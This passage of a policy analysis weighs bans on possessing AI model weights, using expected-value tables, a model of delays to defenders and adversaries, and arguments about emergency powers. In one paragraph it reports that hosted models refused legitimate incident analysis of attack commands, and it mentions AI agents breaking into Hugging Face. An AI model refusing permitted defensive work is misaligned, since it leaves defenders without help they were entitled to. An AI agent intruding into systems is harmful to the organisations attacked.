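| 4 | 15% | 6.5% | 3.8% | 27% |
| 5 | 12% | 8.1% | 1.9% | 53% |
| All five years | | 5.0% | | 8.6% |

A government could use a table like this to set an expiry date for the ban. If it put the probability of an attack at 5% a year, the ban would be worth its cost only while it removed at least 20% of the risk. The ban would meet that threshold for two years if it lost a fifth of its effect each year, and for one year if it lost half.

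The probability of an attack may rise as models improve. If it doubled each year while the ban lost half its effect, the ban's expected benefit would stay the same from year to year. The danger of abuse may also continue after the ban stops working, because the police would still have their new powers, staff and databases.

### Whom a restriction delays

A single figure for the share of risk removed hides the fact that restrictions also delay defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a model that treats the two sides separately. It compares four choices for a developer with a dual-use model, meaning one that people can use for both defence and attack:

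- keep the model on controlled servers
- give selected defenders a head start and then publish the weights
- publish the weights at once with safeguards built in
- publish them at once with minimal restrictions

The people affected fall into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, distil one or find a foreign substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly cannot, so publication helps them a great deal. The third group is defenders, the many separate organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

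If the developer withholds the model, each adversary and defender waits a random time for an adequate substitute. A rate *λ* gives an average wait of 1/*λ* years. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. The chance that someone still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). Publication gives the model to people who would otherwise still be waiting, so the expected capability it adds at time *t* is

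*q* × *e*^(−*λt*),

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. With equal usefulness and a horizon of one year, publication gives adversaries 39% of the model's full value and defenders 50%. Withholding the model would have hurt the defenders more.

This does not prove that publication is better. With an adversary rate of 0.2 and a defender rate of 1.5, publication adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full value in either case, and the damage they do may outweigh the defenders' entire gain.

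A head start helps only if defenders finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. By Commey's formula, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time if defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, and an unlimited head start would hardly improve those odds. With Commey's starting values, in which selected defenders need about five months on average, a six-month head start succeeds about 60% of the time.

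An incident in July 2026 shows how controls can slow defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, its staff first tried commercial models. According to Commey, these refused to analyse the real attack commands, apparently because their safeguards classed the material as offensive hacking. The team finished analysing more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Nobody knows how often this happens, and Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models. But a law that banned its staff from having a model like GLM-5.2 would have removed their fallback.

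Commey also counts the benefits people lose when a developer withholds a model, such as privacy, competition and local control. Commey counts lasting harm once against publication, because nobody can recall published weights. Controlled access can also cause lasting harm, for example if a government captures the company that holds the model, but Commey starts with a value of zero for that harm.

With the starting values, the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years followed by publication with safeguards. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, because the model allowed a maximum of two years. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

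| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best | Narrow range of inputs | Wide range of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once with safeguards | 43.6% | Largest share | 33.4% |
| Head start, then publish | 31.3% | | |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 7.7% | 32.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 0.5% | 10.6% |

Controlled access was best about four times as often in the wide range as in the narrow one only because Commey allowed more extreme inputs, so these shares are not probabilities. How the shares change with each input is more informative. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. Its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of openness grew, and from 25.3% to 12.9% as adversaries found substitutes faster. The benefits of openness therefore mattered at least as much as how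 quickly adversaries found substitutes, which gets far more attention in debates about restrictions.

The model has important limits, most of which Commey acknowledges. Its inputs are illustrations, not measurements. It assumes that the two sides find substitutes independently, which rules out an event that gives both a substitute at once, such as the publication of Kimi K3. The analysis also keeps the discount rate fixed at 35% a year, which seems high for a decision about catastrophes, since a harm five years away counts for only about 17% of the same harm today. The model covers a developer's decision to publish, not penalties for people who already have a copy.

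### Decisions that nobody can reverse

A government has a reason to wait for more information when a decision can't be undone. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, and three months of extra tests would cost $5 billion in delayed benefits. If there is a 1% chance that the tests reveal a danger that would have cost $1 trillion, the delay saves $10 billion on average and is worth it. The same delay would be worth less for a closed model, because the developer could withdraw the model when the danger came to light. It would also be worth much less if a foreign company were about to publish an equivalent model.

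Enforcement powers can also be hard to reverse. A government that builds a system for searching private computers may struggle to dismantle it, and a leader who uses the system to stay in office may make it impossible to remove. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to be careful both about publishing dangerous weights and about policing the people who hold them.

Some scholars argue that a loss such as human extinction is effectively infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept the logic but doubt that it settles anything about AI. Restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger if authoritarian states continued their research, and advanced AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. A permanent tyranny could also count as an infinite loss. Once both sides of the comparison include infinite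 values, the break-even method no longer gives an answer, and people have to go back to arguing about probabilities.

### Preparing now to avoid harsher measures

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now but build the ability to regulate well later. They call this "radical optionality" because it keeps many options open. The case for it rests on four assumptions:

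1. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology this important to national security will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the necessary skills and institutions.

Their proposals include reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers, independent audits, better security for model weights, and more money to hire experts. Most would cost companies little. A reporting rule that the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

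They also want legal definitions that regulators can update quickly. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model, so the law would have been out of date almost immediately.

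Preparation can be worthwhile even if a crisis is unlikely. Suppose preparing costs $2 billion now, and that in a crisis an unprepared government would need measures costing $400 billion, while a prepared one could manage with measures costing $50 billion. If the chance of a crisis is 10%, the expected saving is 10% of $350 billion, or $35 billion, for a net gain of $33 billion. Preparation would still cover its cost if the chance were only 0.6%.

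Winter and Bullock go much further, arguing that governments should be willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount. They claim that even if a policy has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. That depends on how large the effect is. For a $2 billion policy with a 5% chance of success to return a thousand times its cost, success would have to be worth $40 trillion. A modest policy, such as a better reporting form, is unlikely to be worth that much, even if AI transforms the world.

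The calculation also assumes that light controls now would prevent harsh ones later. Winter and Bullock think an ill-informed government is more likely to overreact, and Bullock (2026) adds that companies might prefer competent, targeted rules if the public suddenly demands action. The June order against Anthropic partly supports them, since it was abrupt and shut out far more people than officials had targeted. But government testers had worked on Fable 5 before its launch, so having some expertise did not stop officials from overreacting.

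Even without preparation, harsh measures may not be inevitable. Mueller and Stewart list several attacks after which American leaders showed restraint and suffered no obvious political damage. After a suicide bombing killed 241 American service members in Lebanon in 1983, President Reagan eventually withdrew the troops, and he won re-election the following year. The main response to the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988 was years of police work. Both attacks came before those of September 11, 2001, which drew a very different response. But the government also treated the 2001 anthrax attacks mainly as a police matter, though it spent heavily on vaccine and the postal service, so a crackdown does not seem certain.

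Preparation may also do little about weights that are already public. Reports from American developers would not help the police find copies of a Chinese model. If preparation cut the later bill only from $400 billion to $350 billion, the expected saving would be $5 billion. That is still more than preparation would cost, but the case for it would be much weaker.

Some advocates of early controls would go further and keep ordinary computers from ever becoming dangerous. Governments would slow the improvement of chips and training methods, and expensive AI chips would run only approved code, as phones and game consoles already do, so nobody would need to search homes. Critics answer that people who dislike the limits on a phone can buy an unrestricted computer, whereas a legal mandate might leave them no alternative. They also doubt that a government could suppress research on small machines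 without restricting what scientists publish. The controls would be quite a heavy burden on researchers, though a light one for most users.

### Whether powers stay in reserve

Winter and Bullock recognise that a government with new powers may look for reasons to use them. They reply that most of their proposals provide information rather than coercive power, and they deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They also want elected politicians to supervise the agencies. Bullock admits he cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new authority.

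American experience gives reason to worry, especially about emergency powers. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had repeatedly refused the money. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) quotes him as saying, "I didn't need to do this." He wanted to build the wall faster. He has since used emergency declarations for tariffs and to boost fossil fuel production, according to Michigan Public (2025).

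Emergency powers are easy to invoke and often last a long time. An older count by the Brennan Center, a progressive law and policy organisation, found that the US president could activate 96 of 136 emergency powers with just a signature. Of the 62 emergencies declared under a 1976 law, 34 were still in effect, and the average length was 9.6 years.

Governments also use powers for purposes other than the one that won support for them. Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act lets police search a home in secret and tell the owner later, normally within 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021) describes the section as part of the response to the September 2001 attacks. But Privacy SOS's *Feds overwhelmingly use sneak and peeks in drug cases* reports that only 51 of the more than 11,000 requests for such searches in one government report concerned terrorism. In 2022,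 drug offences accounted for 71% of warrants for these searches, according to U.S. Courts. These uses were legal because the section covers other crimes too. A legislature that wants a power used only against catastrophic AI misuse would have to write that limit into the statute.

Use of surveillance powers can also fall. The FBI's searches for Americans' information in one foreign intelligence database dropped from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, according to AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025). Congress and the FBI had been tightening the rules. This suggests oversight can work, at least where officials must count and publish how often they use a power.

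The reply to radical optionality is therefore strong against a search power held in reserve, and much weaker against hiring experts or protecting whistleblowers. In the worked example, if preparation raised the overall chance of a $10 trillion abuse by a third of a percentage point, the expected harm would cancel the $33 billion gain. A law that let officials search computers in an emergency could easily add that much risk. An office that tests models probably would not, though it might if its staff answered directly to a president who wanted to punish a company. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court had ruled a week earlier that the Federal Trade Commission, a leading technology regulator, is no longer politically independent.

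### Why people using the same model disagree

Suppose someone thinks that a $5 trillion attack has a 10% chance of happening each year, that a possession ban would remove 30% of that risk, and that a $10 trillion abuse has a 0.1% chance each year. On those estimates, the ban would prevent $150 billion of expected harm a year and cost $60 billion, for a net benefit of $90 billion. The table shows how the net benefit changes when one estimate is changed at a time.

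| Change | Yearly net benefit |
|---|---|
| None | +$90 billion |
| Enforcement costs $100 billion instead of $50 billion | +$40 billion |
| Yearly chance of abuse is 1% instead of 0.1% | $0 |
| Ban removes 10% of the risk instead of 30% | −$10 billion |
| Yearly chance of attack is 1% instead of 10% | −$45 billion |
| The last three changes together | −$145 billion |

The financial cost of enforcement matters least here, because reasonable estimates of it probably differ by a factor of two or three. Estimates of the chance of an attack can easily differ by a factor of ten or more, as can estimates of the chance of abuse. The formula multiplies the chance of an attack by the size of the loss, so the two affect the result equally.

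People's estimates of the risk of an attack and the risk of government abuse also tend to be correlated. Someone who distrusts the government is likely to think that officials exaggerate the danger and will abuse their powers. Someone who has worked on preventing pandemics may see a high chance of an attack and think courts can handle abuse. Their results could differ by more than $200 billion a year even if they agreed on every step of the arithmetic.

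Better evidence could narrow some of these gaps. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work. Developers and security agencies could start recording some of these now. Other inputs depend on values. The $10 trillion price for an abuse of power, for example, is partly a judgement about what free elections are worth, and someone who thinks no sum could compensate for losing them will reject the ban at almost any probability of attack.
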